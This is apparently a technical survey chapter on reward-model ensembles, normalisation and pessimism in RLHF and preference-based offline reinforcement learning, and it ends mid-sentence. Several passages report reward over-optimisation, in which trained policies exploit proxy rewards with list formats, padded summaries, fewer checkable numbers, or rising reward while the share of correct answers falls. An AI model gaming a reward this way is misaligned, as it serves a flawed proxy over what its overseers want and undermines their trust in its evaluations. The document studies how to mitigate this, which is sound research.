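Coste and colleagues tested the rules in 2023, using the kind of simulation that Gao and colleagues had introduced. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators and compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues also reversed 25% of the labels in a second version of the dataset, because human annotators often disagree. They fitted ensembles of five smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them.

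They used best-of-$n$ sampling, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and 3,000 training steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

With best-of-$n$, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but scoring by the mean did when the labels were noisy.

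Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. A weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which limited performance considerably.

They also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% with a variance penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$). The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that some members overrated. The penalty discouraged this, but low variance does not show that the remaining labels were right.

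Most of the benefit came from the first few members. Performance improved noticeably from three members to four but usually changed little from four to five, which is consistent with an error that soon levels off as members are added.

The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that the five members fitted the same wrong labels in different ways. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) supports this with a replication that needs much less compute. It averages ten small reward models that take a language model's internal representation of an answer as input, and it trains 12,000 models in all. Averaging again reduced over-optimisation, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

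### Members that share their errors

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with preferences from human annotators. For each task and model size, they used 25 reward models, five from each of five pretrained language models. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest summarisation models, for example, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

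Ensembles were more useful when their members had been pretrained separately. In best-of-$n$ summarisation, answers chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original policy 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose five members were pretrained separately. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model fitted to the same preferences, which may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Ensembles also did better than single models in this evaluation, but it showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

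They then looked for habits that the trained policies had picked up, and found several that even the more varied ensembles encouraged:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers in a list format. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers had that format.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence copied from the source text doubled too.
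- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which leaves less to get wrong.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from the training data. In the summarisation data, for example, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. A model that learns to reward length will keep rewarding it in summaries much longer than any it was trained on, and so will every other member of the ensemble. The policy can then move into a region where the members' labels are all too high but differ little.

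Eisenstein and colleagues note that their findings are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. The studies differ in too many ways to single out one cause. Coste and colleagues used simulated preferences and ensemble members with the same pretraining, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and trained each policy roughly to convergence.

The studies also differ on which combination rule works best. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the other rules overall. More cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller summarisation models. Coste and colleagues' earlier success with the minimum is compatible with this result, because they mostly used very small reward models, whose individual errors were probably large.

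Reward models for robots are normally trained from scratch, so they share no pretraining. They are still trained on the same comparisons with the same network design and preference loss, which is enough to make them agree on the wrong labels in the examples above.

### What later work confirms and revises

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that they cannot eliminate it without further information about unfamiliar answers, because all members may make the same errors on those answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives a direct example, in which a language model was trained on school mathematics problems while several other models evaluated its solutions. The combined reward was smoother than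 a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had happened with one evaluator.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether ensembles still help when new preferences can be collected. Each of its four rounds collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and trained a new reward model. Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one alone. Training a single model on the pooled comparisons worked best, although a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, using the mean or the minimum of their scores worked substantially better and came close to the pooled-data result. These results favour collecting more comparisons over adding ensemble members.

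Afrin and Shihab ran a cleaner test of ensemble size by scoring the same answers with every possible subset of five evaluators. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the evaluators' combined score was used to select one. On 120 test problems, using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Combining scores by their mean selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, while the minimum and the variance penalty both reached 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. These percentages are low partly because the language model solved only 3% of the items, so the test had little power to distinguish the combination rules.

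Their theory also shows why more search can use up what an ensemble gains. If the ensemble's error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then selecting the best-scoring of $K$ answers overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most about

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, apart from any offset that is the same for every answer. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$ again. A single model has $v = 1$ and five members have $v = 0.6$, so for 32 answers the bound falls from 2.63 to 2.04. But with about 320 answers, the five-member bound is back at 2.63. The ensemble permits ten times as much search at the same risk, and beyond that the overstatement can keep growing.

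### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

An ensemble can also help decide which comparisons to ask people for. If all members already predict the same answer, asking seems wasteful, so a common strategy is to ask where their predictions differ. Shin and colleagues used a rule from earlier work on learning by trial and error. If a fraction $p$ of the members predict that segment A will win against segment B, the pair's score is

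$$p(1-p),$$

the variance of a single vote. With five members, a three-to-two split scores 0.24, a four-to-one split 0.16 and a unanimous vote 0. The person then compares the pair with the highest score.

This rule ignores how confident the members are. If half of them give A a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%, the score is 0.25, the same as if the two halves gave 95% and 5%. Shin and colleagues therefore also tested *information gain*, which subtracts the members' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. Information gain is about 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.71 bits in the second.

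They compared both rules with random selection, using a simulated judge. On the smaller maze, each method had only ten comparisons, and the two rules chose five of them. The scores below put a random policy at 0 and a policy trained on true rewards at 100. They cover the five tasks that Shin and colleagues had selected as sensitive to rewards, and each is an average over three training runs:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
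|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Maze2D-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Flow-merge (traffic) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that selection by disagreement beat random selection on all five datasets, but their own figures show it scoring 21 points lower on Flow-merge. It also beat random selection on 10 of 11 further datasets, though these wins are weaker evidence because four were by less than 1.5 points and most came from datasets where rewards hardly matter.

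They also tried replacing the ensemble with *dropout*, which needs less compute. Dropout switches off random parts of one network's last layer, so that repeated passes give different predictions. Choosing pairs by how much these predictions disagreed beat random selection on only one of the five tasks.

Evidence from language models is less favourable. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons with an ensemble did no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving attributed this to the ensemble members' shared pretraining.

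Shared errors are a particular problem when disagreement is used to choose which pairs to compare. In the six-state example, comparing the step from state 2 to state 4 with the step from state 4 to state 5 would reveal the wrong label. But if every member gives those steps labels of about 2 and 3, the vote is unanimous and the pair's disagreement score is 0. Random selection might include the pair, but the disagreement rule gives it the lowest possible priority.

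### Choosing comparisons by their effect on value

Disagreement can also direct questions to places that do not matter. Members may differ most over the exact reward for various ways of falling, which a good policy never needs to know. *OPRIDE* therefore looks for comparisons that would say more about which policy is best. After each answer, it updates the reward models and trains a value function $V_i$ on each one's labels. It then asks for a comparison of the two trajectories that maximise

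$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|,$$

where $V_i(\tau)$ is the value that member $i$ assigns to trajectory $\tau$.

Suppose one member assigns three trajectories values of 10, 8 and 5, and another assigns them 4, 2 and 9. The members differ by 6 on both the first and second trajectories, so that pair scores 0. Both members rate the first trajectory 2 higher than the second, so the answer to that comparison could not tell them apart. On the first and third trajectories, the members differ by 6 and −4, so the pair scores 10. One member rates the first trajectory 5 higher than the third and the other rates it 5 lower, so the answer will be strong evidence against one of them. Adding a constant to all of one member's values does not change the score, which is useful because comparisons do not determine such constants.

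*OPRIDE* tests this rule on simulated robot-arm tasks with only ten comparisons each. All three columns use the same method of policy learning, including heavier discounting where value estimates disagree, so the comparison isolates the choice of questions:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | *OPRIDE*'s rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
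| Door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Selecting comparisons by disagreement beats random selection on three tasks and loses on four, with a slightly lower average (56.8 against 58.1). *OPRIDE*'s rule averages 83.5. Most of its advantage comes from peg-insert-side and sweep, where it scores about 50 to 70 points higher than the alternatives. It adds very little on button-press-wall and reach. Zero rewards scored 29.0 on sweep, so ten random comparisons gave no improvement there, and ten chosen by disagreement apparently lowered the score.

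The value-based rule still depends on differences between members. If they all overrate the step from state 4 to state 5 by the same amount, their values for every trajectory through it rise together, and the score of any pair stays the same.

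## Putting reward models on one scale

Averaging the labels from several reward models, or taking the lowest, assumes that a label of 0.5 means the same thing in every model, which preference comparisons do not guarantee. Without a common scale, the average mostly follows the model whose labels vary most. Normalising the labels corrects this, but it also shifts and rescales the rewards, which can change the policy even with only one reward model.

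### Why members differ in offset and spread

An ensemble member's *offset* is the average of its reward labels. One member's labels may average 0.6 and another's −0.1 even though both fit the comparisons equally well. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the offset, so it depends largely on the member's starting weights.

A member's *spread* is the standard deviation of its labels. It depends partly on when training stops, and members with different starting weights may have different spreads at that point.

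The tanh function at the output also links a member's spread to its offset. At an output of $y$, its slope is $1-y^2$, which is 1 at 0 but only 0.19 at 0.9. The same small change in the input to tanh therefore moves the reward about five times as much in a member whose labels lie near 0 as in one whose labels lie near 0.9. A member with labels near −1 or 1 will tend to have a smaller spread unless training enlarges its weights to compensate.

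All the members can also be nearly flat at once, each giving nearly the same reward at every step, because tiny differences per step add up to enough to fit comparisons of 200-step segments. Tu and colleagues suggest that such indistinct rewards make exploration difficult and learning inefficient. An offline learner doesn't explore, and multiplying flat labels by 20 magnifies their errors as much as the real differences. Flat labels can still cause trouble if the learner uses a term of fixed size, such as a penalty, or if a value network has to distinguish values near 50 that differ by only 0.1.

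### Four ways to combine the labels

Let $\hat r_i(x)$ be member $i$'s label for a recorded step $x$, and let $m_i$ and $s_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of that member's labels over the unlabelled dataset. Its normalised label is

$$z_i(x) = \frac{\hat r_i(x) - m_i}{s_i},$$

which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $N$ members, there are four obvious ways to produce a single reward:

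- **Raw average:** $\bar r(x) = \frac1N\sum_i \hat r_i(x)$.
- **Average, then normalise:** $(\bar r(x) - \bar m)/S$, where $\bar m$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw average.
- **Normalise, then average:** $\frac1N\sum_i z_i(x)$. Tu and colleagues introduced this for offline preference learning as *ensemble normalisation*.
- **Minimum of the normalised members:** $\min_i z_i(x)$.

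Here are the results for a dataset of three transitions and two members:

| | Transition 1 | Transition 2 | Transition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Member B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Raw average | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Average, then normalise | −0.62 | 1.41 | −0.79 |
| Normalise, then average | −0.89 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of the normalised members | −1.22 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

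B's labels vary about 22 times as much as A's, so the raw average follows B almost exactly and ranks transition 1 above transition 3. Normalising before averaging gives A equal weight, which reverses that order. It also halves the label of transition 2, from 1.41 to 0.70, but much of this drop is only a change of scale, because the ensemble-normalised labels have a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. Rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 raises transition 2's label to 1.06.

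Tu and colleagues do not define the function "Norm" in their paper's formula for ensemble normalisation, and the instructions for their software, *Code for In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do not define it either. The instructions' commands train three reward models, save the labels, and then train the policy with an option called `norm_r` switched on. They do not show whether this option standardises the labels, as above, or uses min–max scaling, which maps the lowest label to 0 and the highest to 1.

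With min–max scaling, the ranking of transitions 1 and 3 in the example also depends on whether normalising or averaging comes first. Normalising first gives transitions 1 to 3 labels of 0.06, 0.75 and 0.50, while averaging first gives 0.08, 1 and 0. Standardisation and min–max scaling differ more in their offset, because standardised labels average zero and min–max labels are never negative.

### When the order matters

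Subtracting the mean removes every member's offset in either order, so only the spreads can make a difference. Since $\hat r_i(x) - m_i = s_i z_i(x)$, averaging first and then normalising gives

$$\frac{\bar r(x)-\bar m}{S} = \frac1N\sum_i \frac{s_i}{S}\,z_i(x), \qquad\text{whereas normalising first gives}\qquad \frac1N\sum_i z_i(x).$$

Both are weighted sums of the same normalised labels. If every member has the same spread $s$, the first sum is simply $s/S$ times the second, and every step keeps its rank. With an average correlation of $c$ between the members' labels, that factor is

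$$\frac{s}{S} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}}.$$

For three members and $c = 0.5$, it is 1.22. The order also changes the rewards only by a constant factor if the members have identical normalised labels, even if their spreads differ. Ensemble normalisation can therefore change the relative rewards of different steps only if the members differ in both spread and normalised labels.

Tu and colleagues support their method with the same HalfCheetah plot that showed the raw labels were flat. Normalising the average made these labels more distinct but exaggerated their errors, especially overestimates. Ensemble normalisation gave smaller errors. Some of this difference would appear even if the members had equal spreads, because averaging normalised labels reduces their overall scale whenever the members disagree. The plot would be better evidence if both sets of labels had the same standard deviation.

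Giving members equal weight helps if their spreads are arbitrary. Suppose each of two members learns the true reward plus an independent error of the same variance, but one member's labels are ten times as large as the other's. Relative to the true signal, averaging the raw labels removes only 17% of a single member's error variance, while normalising them before averaging removes half.

Normalising each member's reward labels before averaging does harm if a small spread means that a member has learned little. Suppose the true reward contributes a standard deviation of 3 to one member's labels and error contributes 1, while the other member's labels are pure error with a standard deviation of 1. In the raw average, the signal is 2.1 times as large as the error. Normalising first gives both members' labels the same spread, which increases the useless member's influence and lowers the ratio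 to 0.9.

Tu and colleagues do not report how much the spreads of their three ensemble members differed. The members share a network design, a preference dataset and a loss, so their spreads may have been similar. If so, equal weighting would have changed little.

### Learners that respond to scale or offset

If reweighting has little effect, any gain must come from parts of the learner that depend on the size or offset of the rewards. The three standard algorithms differ in this respect.

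TD3+BC adjusts for scale but not for offset. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning software library, gives the weight on the value term in DI-engine's *TD3_BC* as

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean}\,|Q|},$$

with $\alpha = 2.5$ by default. Doubling every reward doubles $Q$ and halves $\lambda$, so the balance between seeking value and imitating the recordings stays the same. Adding a constant does change the balance. Suppose the values are positive and average 5, and a good action is worth 2 more than a poor one. The value term then favours the good action by $2.5 \times 2/5 = 1$. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises all the values by about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, provided episodes do not end early. The good action is still worth 2 more, but the value term now favours it by only 0.09, and imitation dominates.

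IQL weights recorded actions by an exponential function of $Q - V$, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the weights unchanged when episodes do not end early. But doubling the rewards doubles $Q - V$ and squares each weight, so an action with a weight of 3 gets a weight of 9. In CQL, doubling the rewards roughly halves the effective strength of the pessimism, because the temporal-difference loss grows fourfold while the penalty only doubles.

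### Subtracting the mean when episodes end early

A fall in Hopper or Walker2d ends the episode, so value learning assigns it a value of 0. Once the dataset's reward labels have a mean of zero, falling immediately looks better than continuing whenever the discounted average of future labels is below that mean.

Suppose half the recorded steps have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 3, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A robot in a bad position can earn only 1 per step. With true rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying upright is worth 100 and falling is worth 0. After normalisation, staying upright is worth −100 and falling is still worth 0. For a robot that can earn 3 per step, staying upright is still better than falling, because it is worth +100 after normalisation.

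The zero point also depends on the rest of the dataset. Adding expert recordings raises the mean, so a mediocre walk that scored better than falling can then score worse.

Raw labels are no safer, since their offset is arbitrary and may be negative. Normalisation sets the offset by a fixed rule, but this does not estimate the true offset. Subtracting the mean also removes Walker2d's bonus for staying upright. Min–max scaling leaves no label negative, so it cannot make falling look better than continuing, but it may reward a robot too much for just standing.

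Taking the minimum of normalised members lowers the offset again. For three members with independent, normally distributed labels, the minimum averages −0.85. With a correlation of 0.9 between the labels, it still averages −0.27, so a gait that continues forever with average labels has a return of −27, compared with 0 for falling. Subtracting the mean after taking the minimum would remove this shift, but the objection to a mean of zero would remain.

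### Results with existing algorithms

Tu and colleagues added ensemble normalisation to two standard algorithms and averaged the scores over the nine locomotion datasets, using crowd workers' preferences:

| Algorithm | Without ensemble normalisation | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.29 | 74.24 | 0.95 |
| TD3+BC | 51.86 | 64.08 | 12.22 |

They took the scores without normalisation from Yuan and colleagues instead of rerunning the algorithms. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) warns that implementations of offline algorithms differ significantly in their supporting code, which makes it harder to tell what the algorithm itself contributes. Some of the 12-point gain may come from such differences.

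The TD3+BC baseline is also very noisy. In Yuan and colleagues' results, its scores over three training runs have a standard deviation of 59.1 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 40.5 on Hopper's medium data. If the runs are independent, the average over the nine datasets has a standard error of about 5 points. For IQL, the standard error is about 0.8, nearly as large as the gain. Tu and colleagues do not report the spread of the normalised scores.

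The difference between the two algorithms fits the idea that normalisation helps TD3+BC by removing an offset that IQL mostly ignores. But a large positive offset should only push TD3+BC towards imitation, and TD3+BC scored 26.3 on Walker2d-medium, far below the 68.1 that Li and colleagues obtained by plain imitation. A negative offset could explain that score by making falling attractive. This would not explain the score of 34.8 on HalfCheetah-medium, which is also below imitation, because the robot never falls in that task.

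Unequal scales are unlikely to be the whole problem either. TD3+BC scored well above 64.08 without ensemble normalisation, both with a simulated judge and with a transformer reward model trained on crowd preferences. Yuan and colleagues trained that transformer as a single network, so there were no separate models' outputs to combine.

The missing control is TD3+BC trained on labels that are averaged first and then normalised. If it also scored about 64, the gain would come from the offset or the implementation rather than from giving the members equal weight.

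### Results within a combined method

Tu and colleagues also tested normalisation within their own method, which combines a return-conditioned policy with value learning. The table separates it from their other addition, which gradually increases the weight of the value estimates during training. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

| Dataset | Base method | Normalisation only | Gradual weighting only | Both |
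|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-medium | 80.1 ± 1.4 | 84.8 ± 2.3 | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 86.6 ± 2.8 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 3.0 | 81.7 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 2.8 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 109.5 ± 0.6 | 108.4 ± 0.8 | 109.7 ± 0.3 | 109.7 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper-medium | 81.3 ± 8.8 | 91.4 ± 1.8 | 92.2 ± 3.2 | 90.7 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 84.5 ± 12.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 88.2 ± 2.3 | 92.5 ± 0.9 |
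| Hopper-medium-expert | 109.4 ± 1.8 | 100.8 ± 8.2 | 105.6 ± 4.9 | 109.5 ± 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.7 ± 0.3 | 43.0 ± 0.4 | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 43.6 ± 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 39.9 ± 0.7 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 40.5 ± 0.5 | 40.6 ± 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 78.2 ± 11.6 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 6.4 | 91.9 ± 0.4 |
| Average score | 78.32 | 79.63 | 80.30 | 82.88 |

Normalisation alone raised the average score by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the runs are independent. Changes on some individual datasets were much larger. Scores rose by 9 to 11 points on Hopper-medium, Hopper-medium-replay and HalfCheetah-medium-expert, and became much more consistent between runs. The score on Walker2d-medium-replay fell by 13.9 points, far more than the variation between runs.

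Early endings alone don't seem to explain the fall on Walker2d, since Hopper's episodes also end early and normalisation helped on its medium-replay data. Gradual weighting prevented nearly all of the fall on Walker2d, so the effect of normalisation evidently depends on how the policy uses the value estimates.

When Tu and colleagues added normalisation to gradual weighting, the average rose by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. This is the best evidence that normalisation helps, though the uncertainty is larger if the five runs shared one set of reward models. They also chose the maximum weight on the value estimates separately for different datasets. If they chose it with normalisation on, the comparison is biased towards the full method.

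The paper compares different kinds of normalisation for this method. Its training curves show better convergence and smaller fluctuations with ensemble normalisation, but it reports no final score for averaging first and then normalising.

### Normalising true rewards

Tu and colleagues then applied the same normalisation to true rewards, and performance dropped significantly. They plot the drop but don't state its size. They suggest that normalising precise rewards makes the value estimates inaccurate.

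With true rewards there is only one set of labels, so normalisation just subtracts one constant and divides by another. This loses no information and cannot reweight ensemble members. The drop therefore shows that the method is sensitive to the scale or offset of the rewards, which may also explain its gains with learned rewards.

One possible cause is the removal of the bonus for staying upright. Another is the way the method sets its target returns, which are between 0.5 and 2 times the highest return in the dataset. Suppose full-length recordings have returns from 400 to 600. Twice the highest is 1,200, which is 600 more than the best recording. If normalisation subtracts 500 from every return, the highest becomes 100 and twice that is 200, only 100 more than the best recording. The policy's target would then be a quite different level of performance, although the recordings would still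 rank in the same order.

### Centring before taking a minimum

Offsets matter even more when the ensemble uses the minimum. In the example with members A and B, the lowest raw labels for transitions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.20, 0.52 and 0.10, so transition 2 looks best. Adding 1 to all of B's labels would not change the result of any comparison between segments of equal length, but A's label would then be the lowest for every transition, and transition 3 would look best.

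Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address this problem for language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model $\pi$ implies a reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$:

$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

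Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when answers to that prompt are compared. The rewards for each prompt therefore have their own unknown offset.

Their method, PEPO, splits the preference dataset into $L$ parts and trains one model on each. It then uses the lowest centred reward,

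$$r^-(x,a) = \beta\min_\ell\left[\log\frac{\pi_\ell(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \zeta_\ell(x)\right],$$

where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is meant to be member $\ell$'s average log-ratio over answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. (The published formula multiplies the sum by the number of answers, where an average would divide by it.) Zero then means roughly the quality of an average recorded answer for every member, and the minimum no longer depends on arbitrary offsets.

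PEPO subtracts a mean but does not divide by each member's spread. Its proof requires that, with high probability, an answer's estimated advantage over the recorded answers does not exceed its true advantage. Dividing by each member's spread would put the estimated and true advantages in different units. Ensemble normalisation has no comparable guarantee.

The proof covers a finite set of prompts and answers. For 1,000 prompts with 10 possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, its formula gives an ensemble of 51 members. In the experiments, two or three members were enough to stop the decline that Barla and colleagues saw when they trained with ordinary DPO for too long. Adding more made the results worse for two of the models, since each member then learned from less data. The centring rule also needs recorded answers to each prompt, so it has nothing to average for a new one.

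On a benchmark of user instructions, PEPO's answers beat those of the starting model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two competing methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. These experiments combined the ensemble members one token at a time instead of scoring whole answers, and compared complete methods, so they do not show how much centring contributed.

A language model in this setting only chooses among answers to a given prompt, so using a different offset for each prompt does no harm. In a robot task, an action also affects which state comes next, so subtracting the average label in each state would hide that some states are better than others. Ensemble normalisation avoids this by subtracting a single mean for each ensemble member, computed over the whole dataset.

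## Choosing a policy against the worst plausible reward

Reward models trained in the same way can share an error, and taking their average or minimum doesn't remove it. A more thorough pessimistic method considers every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, including many that no training run would produce. It scores each policy by its worst result under any of these reward functions and chooses the policy with the highest score. Taking the minimum over an ensemble is a rough substitute that checks only a handful of these reward functions. The full method has strong guarantees but is very hard to compute with neural networks, so practical methods approximate it.

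### The confidence set and the max-min rule

The general form of the rule comes from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let $P_r(y_n)$ be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the $n$th answer when the reward function is $r$. The maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ makes the observed answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the usual preference loss. The *confidence set* contains every candidate reward function whose log-likelihood comes within a slack $\zeta$ of the best:

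$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{ r : \sum_{n=1}^N \log P_r(y_n) \ge \sum_{n=1}^N \log P_{\hat r}(y_n) - \zeta \right\}.$$

The chosen policy is then

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ J_r(\pi) - J_r(\mu) \right].$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\mu$ is a *reference policy*, usually the one that produced the recordings. The difference in brackets is the gain in expected return of $\pi$ over $\mu$.

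Zhan and colleagues choose $\zeta$ so that the set contains the true reward with high probability. The $\zeta$ this requires grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. If a reward function predicts the wrong preferences, the gap between its log-likelihood and that of the best fit grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so the set shrinks as more are collected.

The six-state example provides a small test with two candidate rewards, the true rewards and the learned labels. The true rewards fit the four comparisons slightly better (total loss of 1.15 against 1.23), so any confidence set that contains the labels also contains the true rewards. Three paths lead out of state 1. The reference is the average of the two recordings that start there, which is worth 3 under the true rewards and 3.5 under the labels.

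| Path | True return | Return under the labels | True gain | Gain under the labels | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3-5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1-4-5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1-4-6 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The max-min rule chooses 1-3-5, the best path under the true reward, whereas value learning on the labels chose 1-4-5. Applying the rule does not require identifying which candidate reward is true. If the labels had been right, choosing 1-3-5 would have lowered the total reward by 0.5.

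A random mixture of paths does a little better in the worst case. Taking 1-3-5 in two episodes out of three and 1-4-5 in the third gains 0.67 on average under either reward. Some algorithms below return a mixture of policies for a similar reason.

### Why the rule needs a reference policy

The rule needs a reference because comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant. If we subtract 1 from every label in the example, the three paths' returns under the labels fall to 2, 2.5 and 1. Without a reference, every path's lowest return is then the one under the labels, so the rule goes back to choosing 1-4-5. With the reference, the gains in the table don't change, because the reference's return also falls by 2.

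The reference also guarantees a minimum standard. Write $G_r(\pi)$ for the gain and $r^*$ for the true reward. If $r^*$ is in the confidence set, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$G_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} G_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} G_r(\pi).$$

The first step holds because the true gain cannot be lower than the worst-case gain, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case gain of the policies the learner can choose. The recorded behaviour has a gain of 0 under every reward, so if the learner can choose it, $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as the recorded behaviour.

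The learner can do nearly as well as the best policy if the plausible rewards assign similar values to that policy, even if they assign very different values to others. The earlier limit on the damage from wrong labels had two parts, one for underrating the best policy and one for overrating the chosen policy. Max-min choice removes the second part, which is the one that optimistic stitching increases.

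### When the best-fitting reward fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that pessimism can be necessary. They begin with one-step decisions, such as a language model's answer to a prompt, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the error in the maximum-likelihood weights shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

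However, the measure of error ignores any combination of features that never differed between the compared options. Suppose people compare actions A and B many times and never see action C. The estimate for C then depends on the starting weights or on other features C shares with A or B. If that estimate is higher than the one for A, the greedy policy will choose C, and no number of further comparisons between A and B will change that.

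Zhu and colleagues prove that on some problems the greedy policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n$ above 1. Under the same coverage assumption, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They extend this guarantee to tasks with many steps.

They also suggest that existing offline algorithms, including CQL, IQL and ATAC, could provide the pessimism. This is only partly convincing for robots, because these algorithms are pessimistic about actions that are rare in the unlabelled dataset, and an action can be common in that dataset but rare in the preference comparisons.

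### What the comparisons must cover

Zhan and colleagues drop the assumption of a weighted sum and allow any class of reward functions that contains the true one. Their measure of coverage asks how badly a reward function can misjudge the target policy's gain when it does well on the compared pairs. For two trajectories, let

$$\Delta_r(\tau,\tau') = \left[r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')\right] - \left[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\right]$$

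be the error in the difference between their returns. The coefficient is then

$$C = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\mu}\left[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\left[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\right]}},$$

or 0 if that is negative. If a reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on the compared pairs can overstate or understate the target's gain by 0.5, $C$ is at least 5 when the error runs in the harmful direction. The closer the target is to the reference, the smaller $C$ tends to be.

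With $N$ comparisons, the chosen policy falls short of the target by at most about

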